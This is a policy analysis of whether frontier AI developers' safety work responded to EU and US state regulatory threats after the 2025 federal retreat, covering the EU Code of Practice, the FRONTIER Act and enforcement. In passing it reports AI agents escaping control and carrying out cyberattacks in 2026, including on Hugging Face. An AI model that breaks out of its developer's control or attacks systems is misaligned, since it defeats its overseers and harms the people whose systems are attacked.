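# EU and US state AI laws after the federal retreat, and whether AI developers' safety effort followed them

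## The federal retreat and the legal threats that remained

In the mid-2020s several governments wrote rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The rules concern severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or escaping its developer's control. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Starting in January 2025, the US federal government instead dropped the few requirements it had placed on AI developers and tried to stop states from adding their own. Parts of the federal government began to reverse course only in May 2026.

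The same companies do a good deal of safety work that outsiders can observe. They publish documents on how they assess and limit severe risks, test models before release, and occasionally delay a release. They say they do this because they take the risks seriously. A more skeptical explanation is regulatory threat, the cost a firm expects from a rule that a government may pass, tighten or enforce against it. If this explanation is right, firms do safety work to comply with the law or to prevent a harsher one. The federal retreat offers some evidence for judging between the two explanations, because it weakened one source of legal pressure while others remained in the EU, California and New York. Firms also differ in their exposure, which is how much they stand to lose under a given law through fines, lost market access or disclosure duties.

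### The retreat, January 2025 to spring 2026

President Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety-test results to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Biden's order had set no safety standard that a model had to meet, so revoking it relieved firms of few actual duties. The revocation ended the reporting requirement and, more importantly, the prospect of firmer federal rules.

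The administration and its allies in Congress then sought to preempt state AI laws, meaning to displace them with federal law. Republicans wrote a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) recounts that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the moratorium. The Senate removed it by 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. Supporters tried again in the annual defense bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

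After losing in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both provisions. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until mid-March 2026, to identify the onerous laws. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but the National Law Review described the Commerce review as still incomplete in May, about two months late.

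On March 20, 2026, the White House went back to Congress with a four-page framework. It asked for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation.

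None of these measures is a statute, and a president cannot repeal a state law by order. That takes Congress or a court. The pressure may have worked without either in Colorado, which in 2024 had passed a broad AI law imposing duties on companies whose systems make consequential decisions about people. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement. Colorado had already postponed the law once in 2025, though, so the suits may only have hastened a change the state wanted anyway. By spring 2026, developers of the largest models had no federal duties but were still bound by state ones, and a prudent firm would have given the continuing federal effort to remove those some chance of success.

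### The partial return, May to December 2026

The administration's position began to shift when AI companies produced models with strong hacking ability. In early May officials were considering a rule requiring government clearance before certain models could be released, which Kevin Hassett, the National Economic Council's director, compared to drug approval. The order Trump signed at the start of June was much milder and provided for voluntary federal reviews of new models.

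Two days after that order, on June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and submit to independent audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Technology trade groups backed the draft, while labor groups, consumer groups and some AI safety organizations opposed the preemption. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive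 dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

The sponsors then split up the draft. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills from the package passed the House Science Committee in July, and that the rules for the most capable models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. The bill is tougher than the June draft in some respects. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and willfully violating such an order could bring up to ten years in prison.

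The bill's preemption clause also changed. The June draft had a three-year limit, but Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) has no expiry date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its targets. As late as December, a Utah state legislator was still mistakenly attacking the bill for a three-year freeze, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A firm that read the bill had more reason to hope for lasting relief from state law than that debate would suggest.

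Enforcement returned through consumer-protection law. On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency needs no AI statute for this because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices in any trade. It subpoenaed marketing material and documents on security incidents and safeguards, as reported in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. At about the same time, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. By October 1 the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. The investigation could push companies toward better conduct or toward vaguer safety promises, because a company that breaks a published promise may have deceived its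 customers, while one that promised nothing has not.

The day before the FTC's confirmation, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where the heads or senior officers of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signers and notes that Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended without signing. Under the accord, each company is to keep technical controls on its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside evaluator, and assign a board committee to oversee all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method. The accord is not legally enforceable. When asked whether it was binding, Trump said it was "morally" so, according to ABC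 News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord raises the possibility that its measures could later become law.

In the November 3 midterm elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones alone. The roundup also cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. This greatly changed the outlook for developers, because a bill that might have freed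 them from California's and New York's laws might now add federal duties on top of those laws. But the new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and none of the three speakers on the December panel that Keith covered expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

### What stayed on the books

The EU Act stayed in force throughout, and the state laws developed while the federal argument continued. The table lists the laws that affect developers of the most capable models, with the FRONTIER Act as introduced for comparison. The EU's rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The Act classes the most capable of these as carrying systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm, and gives their providers extra duties. The state laws instead use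 the category of large frontier developer, meaning a firm that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has over $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Law | Start date | Whom it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Any firm that offers such a model in the EU; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
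| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on large frontier developers only | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, not law) | None yet | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |

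Illinois added its own bill, SB 315, in 2026, too late to explain anything firms did in 2025. The EU also offers providers a voluntary Code of Practice that they can use to show they comply with the Act.

The EU can fine a large firm far more than California can for a single violation. A hypothetical firm with $20 billion in worldwide revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so it would take 600 violations at the full rate to reach the same sum. If SB 53 changes the conduct of a firm that size, the fine alone can hardly be the reason.

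### Why a firm would regulate itself

Economists worked out the logic of regulatory threat for pollution, well before anyone applied it to AI. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), modeled a regulator and a polluting firm that bargain over a voluntary cleanup. If the talks fail, the legislature may or may not impose a cleanup by law. The firm compares the cost of acting now with the cost it expects if it refuses, and accepts when

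C < p × K

where C is the cost of the voluntary effort, p the probability that the rule passes and K the cost of complying with it. The inequality also caps how much the regulator can get. A firm will agree to more and more cleanup only until C reaches p × K, so a weak threat buys a small effort. Whether the voluntary deal leaves the environment better off than a law would have done depends on the strength of the threat and on which side has the bargaining power.

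*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models the public's role in self-regulation. Citizens must spend time and money to organize and lobby for a law, so firms can restrain themselves just enough that the remaining problem no longer justifies a campaign. The paper reports supporting evidence from data on toxic emissions by US industry.

If this logic governs AI safety, the federal retreat should lead developers to cut voluntary safety work. In an example with invented numbers, a developer spends $40 million a year on safety work that no law requires. It believes that, if the industry neglects safety, a federal statute that would cost it $200 million a year has a 30 percent chance of passing. The expected cost of neglect is 0.30 × 200, or $60 million a year, which is more than the developer spends on safety. After the retreat, the developer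 puts the chance of a statute at 5 percent. The expected cost falls to $10 million, and a firm that cared only about regulation would stop the safety work.

The EU and the states did not retreat. Suppose the firm sees a 25 percent chance that they will tighten their rules if developers disappoint them. Because it has many European customers, tighter rules would cost it $160 million a year. That adds 0.25 × 160, or $40 million, to the $10 million expected cost of neglect from the federal threat. The total is $50 million, so the safety work is still worth its cost. A competitor of the same size with few European customers would lose only $60 million a year from the same tightening. Its expected cost of neglect is $15 million plus the federal $10 million, or $25 million, and it cuts the program. If Congress then becomes more active and the federal probability rises back to 15 percent, the competitor's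 total rises to $45 million and it restores the program.

The simple formula assumes that voluntary effort removes the threat. Usually it only makes the threat less likely, and the gain is the fall in probability multiplied by K. If the first firm's safety work had cut the chance of a federal statute from 30 percent to 15, it would have saved an expected $30 million at a cost of $40 million, and the firm would have had no regulatory reason to do it even under Biden. One company's good conduct may not move a legislature if its competitors behave badly, which gives each company a reason to let the others pay. Firms also have cheaper ways to lower p, such as lobbying. Policy analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) said major technology companies were lobbying Congress for preemption in the spring of 2026. Firms may lobby instead of doing safety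 work, or do both.

### Three kinds of threat

People often say that "regulation" made a company act without specifying the legal threat. The model above covers only one such threat, a law that no legislature has yet passed. A firm can still affect the outcome at that stage, so it has reason to offer something in advance and visibly, preferably together with its competitors. The White House accord looks like such an offer, although nobody outside the negotiations knows what rule, if any, the signers thought they were trying to prevent.

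Once a law is in force, a firm can no longer prevent it, so the firm weighs the cost of compliance against the fine multiplied by the chance that a regulator will detect a breach and pursue it. This gives the firm reason to do what the statute lists, but no reason to do more. The enforcement date also matters. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the power to fine began only a year later, so a firm that feared only fines could have waited to comply.

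The remaining threat is that a stricter law will follow the present one. Even a mild statute shows that legislators are willing to act, and a scandal may lead them to tighten it. A firm worried about this would do more than the current law requires and would care how its conduct looks to the people who might amend it. Such a firm would fear something like Trahan's autumn rewrite, which, according to Politico, would widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The same fear can also make firms more secretive, because a company that shows it can run a demanding test cheaply may find that test required by the next statute. A cautious lawyer might advise keeping the test private.

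### How to check the threat explanation

The timing test is whether safety effort changed when the legal threat did. Federal pressure dropped in January 2025, state law survived the Senate vote that July, and the chance of federal rules rose again from the middle of 2026. If threat drives effort, firms with little exposure to EU or California law should have cut back during 2025 and done more once Congress and the FTC became active again. A firm that maintained or expanded costly work through the retreat, with no other law to fear, would count against the explanation. So would a firm that changed course before the legal news. The evidence from 2025 is easier to interpret than the evidence from 2026, because in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the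 FRONTIER Act, cited such a breakout in the statement Rep. Jay Obernolte's office issued for the bill. A company that tightened its security that August may have been responding to Congress or to the attack.

The content test is whether firms did what the laws require. If firms acted to avoid penalties, their published documents should follow the statute's headings, and the first work they cut should be work the statute omits. If they hoped to forestall a law, their efforts should resemble the bills under discussion. Expensive measures that no law or serious bill requires, such as halting a training run, would be evidence against legal threat as the motive, and so would open neglect of duties that a law imposes. Matching content is weaker evidence than it looks. Legislators in California and Brussels copied much of their text from what leading developers had already published, so only the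 order of events can show who followed whom.

The exposure test compares firms. If legal threats drive safety effort, a company that earns a large share of its revenue in Europe and meets the size thresholds in California and New York should do more than one that could leave those markets or absorb the fines. Very different behavior among firms with similar exposure would count against this explanation, as would a less exposed firm doing more than a more exposed one. Even if more exposed firms do more, legal threats may not be the reason, because those firms also tend to sell to large businesses, which ask about safety for their own reasons. The most informative comparisons are therefore between firms that face the same laws with about the same amount at stake.

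## The EU Code of Practice: what the firms that signed did

The EU AI Act carries far larger fines than the state laws, so if legal threat drives safety work anywhere, it should do so among companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. Most of the best-known ones signed the EU's Code of Practice, which lists what signers promised to do. It is still hard to tell whether the legal threat changed their behavior, because the leading signers were already doing much of what they promised.

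### The duties and the value of a signature

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. The provider must also give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

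Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce large-scale risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission's examples of large-scale risks include hacking, manipulation of the public, violations of fundamental rights, a model escaping human control, and a model contributing to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disaster, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

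The two articles are short and leave open questions such as how much cybersecurity is adequate. Independent experts drafted the Code to fill in the detail, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a standard form for the documentation, and the Copyright chapter commits signers to follow websites' instructions to crawlers and to give rightsholders a way to complain. Both cover obligations under Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55 and applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

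A signer can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signers a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Signers also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. The Act requires the Commission to take a firm's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

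A firm that does not sign has the same legal duties, but it must persuade the AI Office that its own methods satisfy them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a firm compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that it may face more requests for information. Meta has not signed any of the Code's three chapters, and xAI has not signed those on transparency and copyright.

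Signing therefore lowers the cost of proving compliance and probably the chance of a large fine. But it also turns a general duty to reduce risk into a list of specific promises that an official can check, so a firm that planned to do very little might prefer the vaguer duty.

For the first year after the duties began, the Commission could not formally investigate providers, order changes or impose fines. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and restrict a model's availability in the EU, and the Commission has been able to impose the Act's fines. These powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with large European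 sales, losing access to the market could cost more than the fine.

### Who signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. Four are leading model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI), and four are other large technology companies (Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and ServiceNow). The other thirteen are less prominent in general-purpose AI: Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Fastweb, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission listed xAI separately, as a signatory of only the Safety and Security chapter. The best-known Chinese developers are not listed.

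The list of signatories has shrunk since April 2026. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported 26 names on August 1, 2025, and the European Commission showed 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September, eight names had disappeared and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added. The eight are little-known organizations such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, and no leading developer left. The Commission's page does not explain the change, and some of the eight may never have offered a general-purpose model of their own.

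Most of the 21 signatories have little to do under the safety chapter, because it applies only to models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October 2026 that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including Chinese firms. The EU's threat over severe risks therefore concerns perhaps a dozen companies, and not all of them signed.

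### The ten commitments on safety and security

The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, which follow a model from planning to the aftermath of an incident.

1. The signer writes a safety framework setting out how it will assess and limit systemic risks, gives the AI Office an unredacted copy, and reviews it at least once a year.
2. It identifies the systemic risks that its model could create. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
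3. It analyzes each risk by testing the model, estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, and watching how people use the model after release. As a rule, independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.
4. It decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and does not proceed with a model that exceeds it. Virkkunen put the idea bluntly in October 2026, saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as reported in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.
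5. It adds safety measures, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or limiting who can use it.
6. It protects the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, from outside thieves and from its own insiders.
7. It sends the AI Office a model report on the risks and safeguards by the time it releases the model, and updates the report when the facts change.
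8. It assigns responsibility for systemic risk to named parts of the company, funds them, and does not retaliate against staff who raise concerns.
9. It reports serious incidents on a deadline that depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.
10. It keeps records, and publishes summaries of its framework and model reports where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk.

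The most informative documents on this list go to the AI Office, and outsiders may see only summaries. A firm could have greatly improved its testing because of the EU without any visible change in its system cards, the reports it publishes when it releases models. So even if the published record shows that a firm was already doing the work before the law, the firm may have improved privately afterward.

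### Before and after August 2025

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral all signed the Code. The first three had published safety frameworks long before they were required to. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Work on the Code began later, and its drafters mostly followed the companies on frameworks, adopting the same basic design of risk thresholds with safeguards attached.

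Two of the more demanding steps also came before the EU's start date. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and added safeguards. Both firms published their reasoning in system cards. Both steps came months after the federal retreat began, which weakens the case that federal pressure drove them.

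They are less of a problem for the theory that the firms were responding to EU law. The Act had been law since 2024 and companies knew when its duties would begin, so they might have been preparing for them. But each firm was applying thresholds that it had written into its own framework before the Code existed. When Anthropic announced that it would sign, it said the Code advanced principles that the company had long championed. A company might say that because signing changed little, or because it wanted credit for obeying the law.

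Google is the strongest example of a possible EU effect. In September 2025, seven weeks after the duties began, it published a new version of its framework that added harmful manipulation as a tracked danger and expanded its coverage of models that resist human control. Both match risks that the Code requires signatories to address. But Google did not credit the EU, and said the manipulation threshold grew out of its own research. It had also complained about the rules when it signed the Code. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, wrote in a statement quoted by Kroet that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI".

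OpenAI did the opposite on the same risk. Its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from the categories it tracked, while the Code's drafters kept manipulation on their list. If the threat explanation is right, it was strange to do this a few months before signing. OpenAI may have met the EU's requirement in a document written for the AI Office, or it may have judged that nobody would insist on the requirement during a year without fines.

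Mistral, a French company, should feel the threat most, since Europe is its home market. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it joined other developers in pledging to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and it missed that date. Its chief executive then joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act, a week before the Commission published the Code, which Mistral later signed. Mistral's record suggests that European exposure alone did not produce early safety work. But it is one firm, and the comparison with its American competitors is not quite fair, because its models are generally smaller and the safety chapter does not apply to models below the systemic-risk threshold.

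The EU's influence is easier to see where firms had not volunteered anything before, most clearly in incident reports. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their 2026 incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. She added that the reports did not give the Commission a full picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. Without a legal duty, a company would have had little reason to send Brussels anything, though a brief report may satisfy that duty without telling the regulator much.

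Developers did worse on training-data summaries. The duty to publish them began in August 2025, but a year later many developers had published only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some had an excuse, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives providers until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began. Still, this is roughly what one would expect from firms that fear only fines, since a summary can reveal trade secrets and help copyright holders sue, and for the first year firms faced no fines for not publishing one.

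The same law and grace period applied to safety testing and training-data summaries, but the leading firms treated the two very differently. Something other than fear of a European fine that year probably kept the testing going in 2025.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In the requests, the AI Office assumed that companies had used the year to prepare. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55.

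One set of requests dealt with safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Code covers all of these topics, so a signer that had kept its promises should have had answers ready. The Commission did not question every provider, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said in October that the Commission had also sent companies guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The guidance goes some way toward a standard for outside testing, which firms had until then mostly arranged as they liked.

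The other set went to companies that had not published training-data summaries or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv and the legal-news site Mondaq put their number at more than 30. The French news agency AFP reported more than 30 companies for both sets together (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026). Virkkunen's later figures, about ten firms on safety and about 20 on copyright, fit AFP's count better.

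Article 91 of the Act authorizes the requests. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and it can then order changes or restrict the model in the EU. Euractiv described a gentler start, in which the Commission follows an unanswered request with another one and can fine a firm for not responding only after that.

By December the Commission had taken some of these steps with two firms, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) relayed in *AI must remain under human direction* but could not verify. On November 6 the Commission sent both firms further questions about that summer's break-ins by AI agents, and it had their replies by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic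 après les piratages des agents* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. No provider had received a fine for breaching the general-purpose rules.

### Does weak enforcement empty the threat?

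Critics of the EU's approach point first to the AI Office's small staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when the office's powers began. A Commission official gave slightly different figures in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The official said the whole office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The companies the office supervises can hire many more specialists and know their own models far better.

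In November three AI policy organizations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. Their letter, which Uuk (2026) summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results. Their concern has some basis, because under the Code the signer runs most of the tests, decides what risk is acceptable and writes the report.

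Politics may matter as much as either. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate EU law on digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences. A developer might reasonably expect the Commission to hesitate to start another fight over a new and untested law. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence" to the first break-in by an AI agent.

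Because the maximum fine is so large, even a small chance of being fined can be enough to make a firm comply. Suppose the hypothetical firm with $20 billion in worldwide revenue, which faces a maximum EU fine of $600 million, would have to spend an extra $30 million a year to follow the safety chapter. If neglect would bring the full fine, a 5 percent yearly chance of being fined is enough to make compliance worthwhile. If the Commission would impose only a tenth of the maximum, the chance has to be 50 percent, so rare, light fines would not persuade this firm.

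The AI Office's staffing also looks less hopeless next to the number of firms, with 38 safety specialists for about ten companies, or nearly four for each. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French organization that assesses AI companies' risk management, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models, and that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". Her group and others had urged the Commission to use its powers early and "with confidence and resolve".

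The Commission has responded partly by defending gradual enforcement. Its official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and Virkkunen said in November that the Commission always starts by requesting information and may investigate afterward. In a post at the end of August, she had said the Commission was ready to take every necessary step. The Commission says it has also proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 EU budget, and invited outside experts to bid to provide technical help, including testing AI agents. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could matter a good deal, because employees can reveal what a company left out of its report.

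On balance, the critics look right about the first year but too pessimistic about the second. Before August 2026 the Commission could not fine anyone, and the missing training-data summaries suggest that many firms acted accordingly. Since then it has demanded information within weeks and, if Bloomberg's sources are right, come close to opening formal cases against two leading American developers despite Trump's warnings. That should have raised firms' estimate of the risk of enforcement, but it cannot explain anything they did in 2025.

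### The Brussels effect

European law can also shape safety work outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and expanded on it in a 2020 book. It describes companies adopting EU rules worldwide without any other government requiring it. On her account, this happens when the EU market is large, the EU can enforce its rules, the rules are stricter than elsewhere, and companies cannot escape them by moving, because the rules apply based on where the customers are. Companies must also find it impractical to treat Europe separately, which is the condition that matters most here.

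That last condition depends on which of two costs is larger. Suppose a filter that blocks dangerous requests would cost a firm $20 million a year to run for its customers outside Europe, including computing costs and customers lost to mistaken refusals, while keeping a separate European version would cost $8 million. A firm that cared only about European law would use the filter only in Europe. If separation cost $25 million, the firm would use the filter everywhere, and American users would get a European safeguard without any action by Congress.

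Different parts of safety work come out differently in this comparison.

| Part of safety work | Can a firm confine it to Europe? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Hardly | The firm trains one model for all markets, and the results hold everywhere |
| Security of the model's weights | Hardly | A thief who breaks into an American data center gets the same model |
| Training the model to refuse | At some cost | The firm would have to maintain a second version of the model |
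| Filters and monitoring of accounts | Yes | The firm can vary them by the customer's location |
| Incident and model reports | Yes | The AI Office can receive them in confidence |
| Published frameworks and system cards | Partly | Anyone can read them, but the firm can publish less than it tells Brussels |
| Release date | Yes | The firm can launch later in the EU, or never |

The parts of the Code that matter most for severe risks are mostly the hardest to confine to Europe. If the Code leads a firm to test its models better for biological-weapons risks or guard their weights more carefully, the whole world benefits. Reports and paperwork are the easiest to confine, which is unfortunate for outsiders, because a firm can tell the AI Office a great deal and American regulators nothing. The Commission also recognized a regional limit when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic which of their incidents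 had occurred in Europe.

A firm could technically apply its strictest filters only to European accounts, but users can disguise their location, and someone in another country could use the model to plan an attack on Europe. The AI Office would have good grounds to reject a safeguard against biological weapons that applied only in the EU. A filter against copyright infringement or manipulation is easier to limit to one region, since the people it protects are mostly the product's users.

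A sharper version of the timing test compares Europe with other regions. If European law were driving safety work, the measures that a firm can limit to Europe should be stronger there than elsewhere, at least after August 2025. If a firm runs the same filters and publishes the same system card everywhere, then either separate versions are too expensive or the firm wants the safeguards for other reasons. Uniform conduct fits both explanations, but the big signers' conduct before the law applied makes the second fairly plausible.

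The Brussels effect also fails if a firm decides that selling in Europe is not worth the trouble. The maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so it is largest relative to EU sales for a big company that sells little there. For the hypothetical firm with $20 billion in worldwide revenue, a $600 million fine equals about five weeks of European sales if those sales are $6 billion a year, but more than seven months if they are $1 billion. In the second case, the firm has a stronger reason to withhold its models from Europe, or to release only those that carry few duties, and customers elsewhere would then gain nothing from the EU's rules.

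## Meta: the firm that refused the EU Code

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, refused the EU Code outright, so comparing its conduct with the signers' is a good way to see what signing adds. Meta also has a lot to lose, since a fine at the Act's 3 percent maximum would come to almost $5 billion on its 2024 revenue of about $164 billion.

### The refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on July 18, 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code, eight days after the Commission published it and two weeks before the duties began. Kroet (2025) quotes his statement that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". TipRanks carried a longer version of the statement, in which he cited a letter from 44 large European companies,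 including Airbus and Siemens, that asked the Commission to "stop the clock".

Kaplan did not name the measures he had in mind, but his claim that the Code exceeds the Act's scope has some basis. Article 55 requires providers to test their most capable models without specifying who must do the testing, while the Code generally requires independent outside evaluators. His complaint about uncertainty is harder to accept, because the Code was the only way of proving compliance that the Commission had approved in advance. The EU said firms that stayed out would still have to demonstrate compliance, as ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reported.

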